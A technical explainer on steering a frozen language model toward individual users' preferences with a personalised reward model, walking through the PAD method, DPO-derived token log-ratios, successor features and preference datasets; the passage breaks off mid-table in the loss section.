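# Steering a frozen language model toward a user's preferences with a separate personalised reward model

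## What it means to steer a frozen model toward one user's preferences

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and at each step it scores every piece it could write next. Steering a frozen model toward one user's preferences means adjusting those scores using a second model, which rates the candidates by that user's taste. The first model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, never change. Researchers call the general technique reward-guided decoding. Decoding is the step that turns scores into text, and a reward is a number for how good a piece of text is. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a complete system of this kind, Personalized Alignment at Decoding-time (*PAD*), and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

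Their prompt template contains the question "What is needed for self-sufficient living spaces?" and a preference, "expert and comprehensive". A second user might ask the same question but want a short answer in plain words. For both users, the frozen base model has written "To make its own electricity, the home needs", and its most likely next words are "solar", "photovoltaic" and "some". Steering happens after the base model scores these words and before one is chosen. The reward model adds a bonus to the score for "photovoltaic" for the first user and a penalty for the second. The two answers diverge at that word and tend to drift further apart, because each later word depends on the ones before it.

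### Tokens, logits and softmax

The pieces are tokens. A token can be a whole word or part of one: "learning" more often splits into "learn" and "-ing", as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, explain. The vocabulary, meaning all the tokens a model can write, has about 128,000 entries in Meta's Llama 3. At each step the last layer of the network outputs one number, a token score or logit, for every entry. The softmax function turns the logits $\ell$ into probabilities that sum to one:

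$$p(v)=\frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{\ell_u}}$$

In this example, the second model adds 1.5 to the logit of "photovoltaic" for the expert and subtracts 1.5 for the user who wants plain words. The numbers are invented, and the example treats each word as one token and leaves out the rest of the vocabulary.

| Next word | Base logit | Base probability | Expert user | Plain-words user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
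| solar | 2.0 | 67% | 36% | 82% |
| photovoltaic | 1.0 | 24% | 59% | 7% |
| some | 0.0 | 9% | 5% | 11% |

Adding a number to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token, here by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. A modest bonus can therefore change which of two closely matched tokens is more likely, but a token that the base model considers extremely improbable will remain improbable. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it cancels in the fraction. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant shared by the whole vocabulary, so some formulas add the reward to logits and others to log-probabilities, with the same result.

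The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Its logarithm is therefore a sum over tokens, which later allows a judgement about a complete answer to be split into one number per token.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

People find it hard to write down what makes an answer good and much easier to say which of two answers they like better. A reward model learns from such choices. In the usual design, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, it is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt and a response. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links those numbers to choices:

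$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance either way, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. One can read the formula as describing a person who sees each answer's reward plus some random noise and picks whichever looks higher. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the loss $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$ over many pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. Because it depends only on the gap between the two rewards, the absolute level of a reward has no meaning.

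Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then tunes a language model $\pi$ to write responses that earn high reward. Left alone, such tuning would exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the standard objective charges for moving away from a reference model, an untouched copy of the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

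The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over text that the tuned model $\pi$ writes. It is zero when $\pi$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ agree, and grows as they separate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for penalising this divergence. The penalty keeps the model near text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the output from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers. The constant $\beta$ is the KL coefficient, and a larger value keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model.

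This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the less likely answer has a reward higher by 1. Its probability rises to 40% with $\beta=1$ and to 65% with $\beta=0.5$. Computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible because it sums over every possible response, so RLHF approaches the solution by trial and error, usually with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which researchers have found computationally demanding and often unstable.

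Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, goes around the sum. Solve the equation above for the reward and it becomes

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards. The remaining loss depends only on the probabilities that the tuned model and the reference model give to the chosen and rejected responses. Ordinary gradient training can minimise it without a separate reward model or trial and error.

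For steering, the useful part is a by-product. A language model tuned this way, set beside the copy it started from, is itself a reward model. Its reward is the log-ratio, and the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. If the tuned model gives "photovoltaic" a probability of 0.30 and the reference model gives it 0.10, the log-ratio is $\log 3$, about 1.1, which is exactly the sort of number one could add to a base model's score. (That one token's log-ratio deserves to count as that token's reward takes a further derivation.)

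### Why neither one reward nor one model per user is enough

Nothing in this method depends on who is asking. Suppose 70% of annotators, the people who supply the comparisons, prefer the expert answer about self-sufficient homes and 30% prefer the plain one. The best-fitting reward gap is then about 0.85 in favour of the expert answer, which gives $\sigma=0.7$, and RLHF pushes the model toward that answer for every user. If the annotators split evenly, the best-fitting gap is zero, so the reward model rates the two answers equal even though every annotator prefers one of them.

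When there are more than two possible answers, the highest reward can go to one that is no user's first choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that Bradley-Terry training, given unlimited comparisons and a reward that can take any value for each response, ranks responses exactly as the Borda count does, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) had already proved a version of this result for RLHF, with the annotator's identity as one case of context hidden from the model. Consider four answers: expert, plain, halfway and vague. Half the users rank them expert, halfway, vague, plain, and the other half rank them plain, halfway, vague, expert. The halfway answer gets the highest reward because it beats a random alternative two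 times in three, while the expert and plain answers each do so one time in two. Real reward models are trained on far fewer comparisons and have to generalise from them, so they match the Borda count only approximately, but the method still favours broadly tolerable answers.

Personalisation matters more when people's preferences differ more. Nearly everyone wants a helpful and friendly tone, and a single reward handles that well enough. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) distinguish these shared preferences from individual ones, and add that one person's preferences also change with the situation. They write the personalised reward as $r(x,y,u)$, with the user $u$ as a third input.

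An obvious remedy is to tune a model for each user. Full RLHF would require a new round of PPO for every new reward, so researchers have mostly tried a lighter method, the LoRA adapter, which is a set of small trainable matrices attached to a frozen model. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) reports that OPPU, a method that gives each user a private adapter, still needs 4.19 million parameters per user. At two bytes per parameter, a million users would need a little over 8 terabytes. A large company can store that, but it would probably find it harder to do a million training runs and get enough data for them, because, as Xie and colleagues note, one person's interactions with a system are often too few to learn much from.

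However, it has become harder to defend steering on the grounds that personal fine-tuning requires too many resources. Sui and colleagues searched for shared directions in adapters trained separately for different users. They found that 32 directions, 0.8% of the available dimensions, captured between 54% and 68% of the adapter changes of users left out of the search, against 0.78% for random directions. Much of a private adapter is therefore the same from one user to the next. Their system trains shared components once and then fits eight numbers per user. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) uses a related method with about 32,000 numbers per user and reports a 130-fold saving over private adapters. These results also support PAD's assumption that a system can learn most of what it needs once, for everybody, and keep the personal part very small.

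### From one general reward to a reward for each user

Researchers were steering frozen models before they began personalising them. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a separate "prefix scorer" to predict, from a partial response, the reward the full response would earn if the base model finished it alone. At each step, they added a multiple of that prediction to the base model's scores. This kept the reward adjustable after training, whereas tuning a model fixes the reward during training. They also found that a scorer trained for one base model worked with another, and that several scorers could be combined during generation.

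*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses a simpler method. It takes the base model's most likely next tokens, appends each one to the text so far, runs an ordinary reward model on the result, and adds the weighted reward to the token's score. On a public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, this raised the average reward by 19.56% over plain decoding, but some increase was almost guaranteed because the same reward model did both the steering and the grading. In a separate, more informative comparison, GPT-4 preferred the steered answer or called a tie in 64.33% of cases. Another weakness is that the reward model was trained on complete responses but had to judge partial ones during generation.

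Both systems steered everyone the same way unless someone supplied a different reward. Chen and colleagues made the reward depend on the user. Their reward model learns features of text, and weights derived from a description of what the user wants determine how much each feature counts. A new preference therefore needs new weights but no new reward model. The log-ratio from DPO gives a value for every token, so the fragment problem is at least less severe.

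Three papers from 2026 continue this work. *CARD*, by Song, Wu and colleagues, groups similar users, trains one adapter per group and corrects the scores with a small vector for each person. *EXACT* picks readable preference attributes from a few pairs labelled by the user and needs only the base model at generation time. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* returns to a general reward and aims for text that scores higher but stays close to what the frozen model would write.

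### The models involved and the order of work

PAD uses several models that are easy to confuse, partly because most of them can come from the same family. In the main experiments, the base model was a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the reward model also started from a Llama 3 of the same size.

| Part | Job | Does it change in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Writes the text and proposes the next tokens | No |
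| Backbone | Learns the features of text that all users share | Yes, in the first stage |
| Reference model | Untouched copy of the backbone, the baseline for the log-ratio | No |
| Preference head | Turns a described preference into a preference vector $w$, one weight per feature | Yes, in the second stage |

The personalised reward model consists of the tuned backbone, the reference model and the preference head. The base model is separate, and Chen and colleagues paired one trained reward model with base models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama families without retraining the reward model. The reference model and the base model both stay frozen, but only the base model proposes text. Running all of them together takes time and memory at every token.

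The letter $\beta$ also has two meanings. In training, it is the KL coefficient, which sets how far the backbone may move from the reference model. In PAD's decoding formula, it is the guidance strength, the multiplier on the reward term added to the base model's log-probability. Raising the KL coefficient keeps the model closer to its starting point, while raising the guidance strength moves the text further from what the base model would have written.

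Building such a system comes down to eight jobs, roughly in this order:

1. Derive the rule that turns a user's reward into a change in each token's score.
2. Prepare pairs of chosen and rejected responses, each labelled with the preference it reflects.
3. Train the backbone on the shared features, then freeze it and train the preference head.
4. Find the preference vector for the user at hand, who may want something absent from the training data.
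5. Generate text with the combined scores.
6. Count the time and memory that the extra models take.
7. Test whether the text suits the user, preferably with a judge other than the reward model that did the steering.
8. Choose between steering and its cheaper rivals, such as writing the preference into the prompt or generating several answers and keeping the best.

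## From a user's reward to a change in each token's score

A user judges whole answers, but a model writes one token at a time. Steering therefore needs a way to turn "this person likes expert answers" into a number for "photovoltaic" at the moment when that word is a candidate. Chen and colleagues do this by multiplying each token's base probability by a factor that depends on the user:

$$\pi_{\text{PAD}}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\lambda\,w^{\top}\log\frac{\hat\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big)$$

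Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is a candidate token, $\hat\pi_\theta$ is the tuned backbone, $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $w$ is the preference vector. The symbol $\propto$ means that we still have to divide by a constant to make the probabilities sum to 1. We write the guidance strength as $\lambda$ to distinguish it from the KL coefficient $\beta$.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to DPO by some of the same researchers, is the source of most of the argument behind the rule. Chen and colleagues added the user, and their additions contain most of the derivation's weak points.

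### Writing as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning is the study of how to choose well when each choice affects the next. Problems are usually set out as a Markov decision process, which has states, actions and rewards. For text, the state is the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is always the current text with that token added, so chance plays no part in it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a language model is already one because it gives every possible next token a probability. The process ends when the model writes its end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

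Chen and colleagues assume that each token earns a reward, and that this reward splits into a part about the text and a part about the user:

$$R(p,s,a)=w_p^{\top}\phi(s,a)$$

The vector $\phi(s,a)$ holds the features of a token in its context, and $w_p$ holds the weights for preference $p$. Suppose there are two features, technical and brief, and "photovoltaic" scores 0.9 on technical and 0.2 on brief. For an expert user with weights 1 and −0.5, the reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For a user who prefers plain words, with weights −1 and 1, it is −0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7. (The numbers are invented, and the features a network learns do not come with labels.) Separating the features from the weights should let a system learn $\phi$ once and swap $w$ for each person.

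### Looking ahead to the rest of the answer

A token's own reward is a short-sighted guide. "Photovoltaic" takes up little room, but it tends to commit the answer to explaining cells, inverters and efficiency, and a user who wants brevity should count that against it now. The Q function does the looking ahead. It is the total reward one can expect from this token to the end of the text, if policy $\pi$ does the writing:

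$$Q^{\pi}(p,s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{T}w_p^{\top}\phi(s_i,a_i)\Big]=w_p^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{T}\phi(s_i,a_i)\Big]=w_p^{\top}\psi^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the sum. This leaves $\psi^{\pi}$, a vector of successor features, which are the expected totals of each feature over the rest of the text. The idea goes back to Dayan in 1993, and Barreto and colleagues used it in 2017 to transfer what an agent learned on one task to others. If "photovoltaic" leads on average to a total of 6 for technical and −4 for brief, its Q is 8 for the expert user and −10 for the other, a much wider gap than for the single token.

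The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected reward from state $s$ before the next token is chosen. The advantage, $Q-V$, measures how much choosing a particular token raises or lowers that expectation. At any one step, $V(s)$ is the same for every candidate token, so subtracting it never changes which one scores highest.

### Reading the forecast off a tuned model

Computing Q directly would mean averaging over every way the answer could continue. *From r to Q* avoids this by showing that a model trained with DPO already supplies the forecast. Under the KL penalty, the best policy has the form

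$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta},\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_{a}e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

This is a softmax with $Q^*$ as the logits, and $V^*$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. If there are two possible tokens with $Q^*$ values of 2 and 1, and $\beta=1$, then $V^*$ is about 2.31 and the probabilities are 73% and 27%.

A second equation, the Bellman equation, ties each step to the next:

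$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$$

The worth of a token is its immediate reward, plus a charge for choosing something the reference model finds unlikely, plus the value of the state it leads to. (The charge is an addition because the logarithm of a probability is negative. Once the text has ended, $V^*$ is zero.) Taking logarithms in the softmax equation gives $\beta\log\pi^*=Q^*-V^*$. Substitute the Bellman equation for $Q^*$ and move the reference term across, and the result is

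$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

The left side is the KL coefficient $\beta$ times the token's log-ratio, and two models are enough to compute it. The right side is the token's own reward plus the change it makes in $V^*$, the forecast of the reward still to come. Suppose all the reward arrives at the end of the text, $\beta$ is 1, and $V^*$ rises from 2.0 to 3.1 when "photovoltaic" appears. The log-ratio for "photovoltaic" is then 1.1. A decoder can use this number without simulating the rest of the answer, because the number already includes the forecast.

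When we sum the equation over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel in pairs, so the total reward equals $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios, plus $V^*$ of the prompt. That last term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, as $\beta\log Z(x)$ does in DPO, so training on complete responses is enough to produce a number for every token.

The token scores are not unique, because moving a point of reward from the fifth token to the sixth leaves every complete answer's total unchanged, and comparing complete answers can't detect the move. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is harmless, because for any token-level reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, some log-ratio gives the same preferences between answers and the same best policy. "Token reward" is a convenient name for the log-ratio, but it is safer to read it as an advantage than as the intrinsic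 worth of a word.

The proof concerns an ideal model, and a trained one might still assign credit to the wrong tokens. Rafailov and colleagues examined this in a 2.8-billion-parameter model that they had tuned by DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, the writer had named a salary range of 38,000 to 45,000 at a job interview and received an offer of 38,000. The researchers took a correct summary and changed the offer to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The log-ratios changed markedly at the altered words and barely changed elsewhere, although training had compared only whole summaries. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a few examples that the researchers inspected by eye.

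*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence, though for general rather than personal preferences. It compares several decoding methods across six datasets and four models, with a reward model as the judge. Emulated fine-tuning, which uses the log-ratio from one pair of models to steer a third, earned a higher average reward in all 24 combinations than greedy decoding, which always takes the tuned model's most likely token. The paper's own method picks the token with the highest log-ratio among those that are plausible under the tuned model, and it outscored emulated fine-tuning in all 24.

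The restriction to plausible tokens is needed because log-ratios are unreliable for rare ones. If tuning raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, its log-ratio is 2.3, twice that of "photovoltaic", even though the change could easily be noise. PAD partly guards against this by adding the base model's log-probability and considering only the base model's most likely tokens. Even so, a reward model that ranks finished answers well may score single tokens poorly. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for personalised reward models in particular.

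### Adding the user and a different base model

Nothing in the log-ratio depends on $w$ yet. Chen and colleagues bring the user in by assuming that a model's log-probabilities for a given preference are a weighted sum of shared ones:

$$\log\pi(a\mid s,p)=w_p^{\top}\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)$$

Applying this substitution to both the tuned backbone and the reference model gives the log-ratio $w_p^{\top}\log(\hat\pi_\theta/\hat\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The features, which were originally properties like "technical", are now log-probabilities. The paper states this substitution without proof.

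It cannot hold exactly in general, because a weighted sum of log-probabilities need not correspond to probabilities that sum to one. For example, averaging the log-probabilities of a 50/50 and a 90/10 distribution over two tokens gives "probabilities" of 0.67 and 0.22, which sum to 0.89. During generation, the shortfall cancels because it is the same for every candidate. It does not cancel in training, because it varies from one state to the next and the chosen and rejected responses pass through different states.

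The remaining step is to let another model do the writing. The tuned backbone is, trivially, the reference model multiplied by the ratio $\hat\pi_\theta/\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Put the base model in the reference model's place, raise the ratio to the power $\lambda w$, and the result is PAD's rule. Rafailov and colleagues had already written down the version without $w$, as a description of earlier methods that steer one model with a pair of others. In logarithms it is an addition:

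$$\text{score}(a)=\log\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)+\lambda\,w^{\top}\log\frac{\hat\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

In its standard setting, PAD takes the candidate with the highest score at each step.

A simple check shows how much of this is new. Let $w$ be the single number 1, set the guidance strength to 1, and use the reference model as the base model. The reference probabilities cancel:

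$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\frac{\hat\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}=\hat\pi_\theta$$

The output is exactly the same as the tuned backbone's, so steering has no benefit over running the backbone alone. Anything steering adds has to come from changing $w$, the strength or the base model.

When $w$ is a single number, changing it is the same as changing the strength, because only the product $\lambda w$ enters the rule. When $\lambda w = 0$, the base model is unchanged. When $\lambda w = 2$, if tuning had tripled a token's probability, the rule multiplies its base probability by 9 before normalisation. Berdoz and colleagues mention an earlier method, decoding-time realignment, which adjusts the strength in this way to imitate models trained with other KL coefficients without training them. But this changes only the strength of one fixed set of preferences. To favour different words for different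 people, $w$ needs several components that act on different things, or the log-ratio itself has to depend on the person.

### Two values for Q minus V

PAD's appendix gives two inconsistent expressions for $Q^*-V^*$. The derivation begins with $Q^*-V^*=\beta\log\pi^*$, which agrees with *From r to Q*, but the definition of the decoding rule sets the same difference equal to the weighted log-ratio. The two expressions differ by $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *From r to Q* is also imprecise here, since it derives the first expression and later calls the log-ratio the optimal advantage.

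Leaving the reference term out of Q, so that $\tilde Q=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$, fixes the problem. Then $\tilde Q-V^*$ is exactly $\beta$ times the log-ratio, and the best policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(\tilde Q-V^*)/\beta}$. PAD's final rule uses the log-ratio, so only the notation needs correcting.

Adding the tuned model's log-probability to the base score, instead of the log-ratio, would give bad results. Suppose the reference model gives "solar" a probability of 0.7 and "photovoltaic" 0.1, and tuning for expert readers changes these to 0.5 and 0.3. The log-ratio is higher for "photovoltaic", as it should be. The tuned model's log-probability is still higher for "solar", so adding it would push the expert's answer toward the wrong word. Berdoz and colleagues point out that, in general, a tuned model inherits the biases of its reference model. If the reference model makes the worse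 of two answers nine times as likely as the better one, and the better answer's reward is higher by 1, then with $\beta=1$ the optimally tuned model still makes the worse answer about 3.3 times as likely. Dividing by the reference probabilities removes this inherited bias.

PAD's derivation also drops a factor of $\beta$. The exponent multiplies the advantage by $\beta$, and the advantage already contains a $\beta$, so the final formula should have $\beta^2$ but has only $\beta$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that $\beta$ becomes an adjustable weight there, and since they set it to 1.0, squaring it would have made no difference. In the check above, a strength of 1 returns the tuned backbone whatever KL coefficient was used in training. Anyone who trains with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and copies that number into the decoding formula will therefore steer at a tenth of the natural strength.

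### When the base model is not the reference model

PAD's main experiments do not meet the check's conditions, because the base model had received further supervised training and the reference model had not. The mismatch is larger when the base model is Gemma or Mistral.

The mismatch would do no harm if complete responses were reweighted. Multiplying the ratios along a whole response gives $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ up to a constant, so reweighting all of the base model's possible responses by that product would give the exact RLHF solution for that base model. Choosing one token at a time causes a problem because the log-ratio includes a forecast of how the answer will continue, and that forecast is based on a suitably tuned reference model writing the rest. The score leaves out a correction, which is the average product of all the later ratios over the continuations that the base model would write.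 That average is exactly 1 when the base and reference models are the same and the strength and weight are 1. Otherwise it varies from token to token.

Suppose a user wants clear explanations, a clear answer has a reward of $\log 4$, an unclear one has a reward of zero, and $\beta$ is 1. The reference model and the base model both give "photovoltaic" and "solar" equal chances. After "solar", both write a clear answer half the time. After "photovoltaic", the reference model writes a clear answer nine times in ten, but the base model, which is weaker on technical matters, does so only one time in ten. The log-ratio reflects the reference model's answers, so it raises "photovoltaic" from 50% to 60%. The correct adjustment for this base model would lower it to 34%, because the base model usually writes an unclear answer after that word.

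Real models from good families are probably more alike than that, and both the prefix scorer of Mudgal and colleagues and PAD's reward model worked with other base models. But these results are for particular models, and the derivation doesn't guarantee them. The formula also requires each token to have a probability under both the reward model and the base model. Gemma, Mistral and Llama 3 split text into different tokens, so a working system needs a way to match them, which the formula doesn't include.

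### Successor features belong to one policy

Successor features are attractive because evaluating a fixed policy $\pi$ for a new user requires only a new $w$. If $\psi^{\pi}$ is known, $w^{\top}\psi^{\pi}$ is the exact value to that user of letting $\pi$ finish the text. But the best policy for that user would finish the text differently, so its successor features would differ too.

Suppose an answer that opens with "solar" can continue as fully technical or fully plain, while one that opens with "some" always ends up half technical and half plain. Ignoring the KL penalty, a policy learned for technical readers always follows "solar" with technical text. Under that policy, the successor features of "solar" are 1 for technical and 0 for plain, and those of "some" are 0.5 and 0.5. For a new reader who cares only about plainness, these features give "solar" a value of 0 and "some" a value of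 0.5, so the system opens with "some" and gets a reward of 0.5. The best plan was to open with "solar" and continue plainly, for a reward of 1.

The KL penalty makes the dependence on $w$ smoother without removing it. Write $\Phi$ for the total features of the rest of the answer. Working back from the last token, the equations for $V^*$ give

$$V^*_w(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{w^{\top}\Phi/\beta}\big]\approx w^{\top}\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\Phi]+\frac{1}{2\beta}\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}\big(w^{\top}\Phi\big)$$

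The first term on the right is linear in $w$ and uses the reference model's successor features, which is the form PAD assumes. The second term grows with the square of $w$, so doubling every weight quadruples it. Fixed features are therefore a good approximation for mild preferences or a large KL coefficient, and a worse one for a user with strong and unusual tastes, who has the most to gain from personalisation. PAD fits the preference head to actual comparisons, however, so the weights can offset some of the error for preferences that the training data covers.

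Barreto and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the solutions to several tasks and choosing, at each step, the action that looks best under any of them. PAD's bound for unseen preferences follows the same argument and assumes a stored solution for each earlier preference. However, PAD's decoding algorithm uses a single reward model.

### One log-ratio and 4,096 weights

The largest gap is how to compute the product $w^{\top}\log(\hat\pi_\theta/\hat\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A backbone and a reference model each give one probability for a token, so together they give one log-ratio, but PAD's preference head is a linear layer with 4,096 outputs. Combining 4,096 weights with a single number needs a further rule, which Chen and colleagues do not state.

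One could take the formula literally and learn a separate log-ratio for every feature. Lin, Jiang and colleagues describe in *PARM* an earlier system, GenARM, that works this way on a small scale. It trains one reward model per preference dimension and combines their outputs using the user's weights. Lin and colleagues object that running several reward models makes generation take more computation. This approach would be infeasible with 4,096 features, and PAD instead trains only one reward model.

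Another possibility is that the code reduces the 4,096 outputs to one number, for instance by averaging them. The preference vector would then only scale that number, so two users with positive weights would give bonuses to the same tokens and differ only in the size of the bonus. Most of the personalisation would have to come from elsewhere, possibly from the prompt, since PAD's training template writes the preference above the question. A backbone trained on such prompts can learn to give "photovoltaic" a positive log-ratio after "expert and comprehensive" and a negative one after a request for plain words, without using $w$. Read literally, however, PAD's decoding algorithm starts from the instruction alone and uses the preference only to compute $w$.

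A third reading fits the dimensions better. Inside Llama 3 8B, the last layer describes the text so far with a vector $h$ of 4,096 numbers, and the logit of token $v$ is the product of $h$ with a vector $u_v$ belonging to that token. The weights could scale the entries of $h$ one by one:

$$\ell_v=\sum_{j=1}^{4096}w_j\,h_j\,u_{v,j}$$

This is linear in $w$, as the theory requires, and reduces to the ordinary backbone when every weight is 1. That matches the first training stage, where the algorithm sets $w$ to 1. This form would also allow users to differ in which tokens they favour, but it is still a guess about the implementation.

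Anyone rebuilding the system can easily check which kind they have by ranking the candidate tokens by reward for several users, keeping the text and prompt fixed and changing only the preference vector $w$. If the order is always the same or exactly reversed, $w$ is only setting the guidance strength.

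## Preparing the comparisons and computing the ranking loss

Training on comparisons makes the backbone's log-ratios follow people's preferences. Each record has a prompt, a chosen response, a rejected response and a label for the preference or user behind the choice. For the question about self-sufficient homes, a record labelled "expert" has the technical answer as chosen and the plain one as rejected. A record labelled "plain words" reverses them, so the two records would cancel out without the labels.

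A label can be a description or a user number. Thousands of records can share a description such as "expert", but a user number covers only one person's choices.

### PAD's simulated preferences

Chen and colleagues used descriptions. They took about 225,000 items from three public sources:

| Source | Items | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | 160,000 | Helpful, harmless, humorous, and combinations of these |
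| HelpSteer2 | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Harmless |

Chen and colleagues scored a public collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness using the procedure from Rewards-in-Context, an earlier method that writes target scores into the prompt. They then kept pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 to 1.5. The lower limit removes near-ties, whose order could easily be an accident of scoring. They give no reason for the upper limit, but answers with very different scores probably differ in obvious ways and teach the model little about finer distinctions. For HelpSteer2, they compared the scores that came with the dataset. Anyone rebuilding the data will find gaps in their description. They mention pairs from another dataset, UltraFeedback, but don't list it as a source, and they give no pairing rule for BeaverTails.

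PAD's template puts the preference in the prompt, which has an instruction to follow a principle, then the principle, then the user's question. The published example uses "expert and comprehensive", and neither word is among the training labels in the table.

These labels name qualities of text, not particular people, and a score is used to decide which answer has more of the quality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated preferences with explicit prompts, whereas real preferences are often implicit in someone's instructions or past conversations.

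### Comparisons from real people

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They asked each participant to hold six conversations with language models. The participant typed an opening message, saw up to four answers from different models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which the participant didn't see. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, which gave two answers per turn. This produced 68,371 ratings, or about 46 per person.

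Turning ratings into pairs takes some judgement. Four different ratings give six pairs, but all six are about one prompt. In later turns, both answers come from the same model, so they are more alike and their scores are closer. Rezk and colleagues trained with an average of 22.1 comparisons for each of 1,232 people, then adapted the reward models to 139 people with an average of 14.5 comparisons each. PAD, by contrast, uses 30,000 items from BeaverTails for "harmless" alone. Fourteen comparisons are far too few to fit 4,096 weights from scratch, so any method for real users has to learn mostly from other people's data.

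Another language model could supply more labels by playing the user, but it would often get them wrong. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later. Each participant talked to four models, then rated and ranked the conversations. Given the participant's profile and the same four conversations, GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, against 25% by chance. The conversation that participants rated highest was also the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time.

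### The loss for one pair

The loss starts with the sum of the log-ratios over all $T$ tokens of a response:

$$S(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\hat\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Write $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one. PAD's loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\,w^{\top}\big[S(y^+)-S(y^-)\big]$$

Here $\beta$ is the KL coefficient and $m$ is the margin. The loss is the DPO loss with the preference vector $w$ added, and training minimises its average over all the pairs. The examples below treat $w$ as a single number because Chen and colleagues do not explain how 4,096 weights combine with one log-ratio.

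Suppose the chosen response has a sum of 3.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The tuned backbone then makes the chosen response about 20 times as likely as the reference model does, and the rejected one about 2.7 times as likely. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the loss depends on the weight as follows:

| Weight $w$ | Margin | $\sigma(m)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.598 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.513 |
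| −1 | −0.2 | 0.450 | 0.798 |

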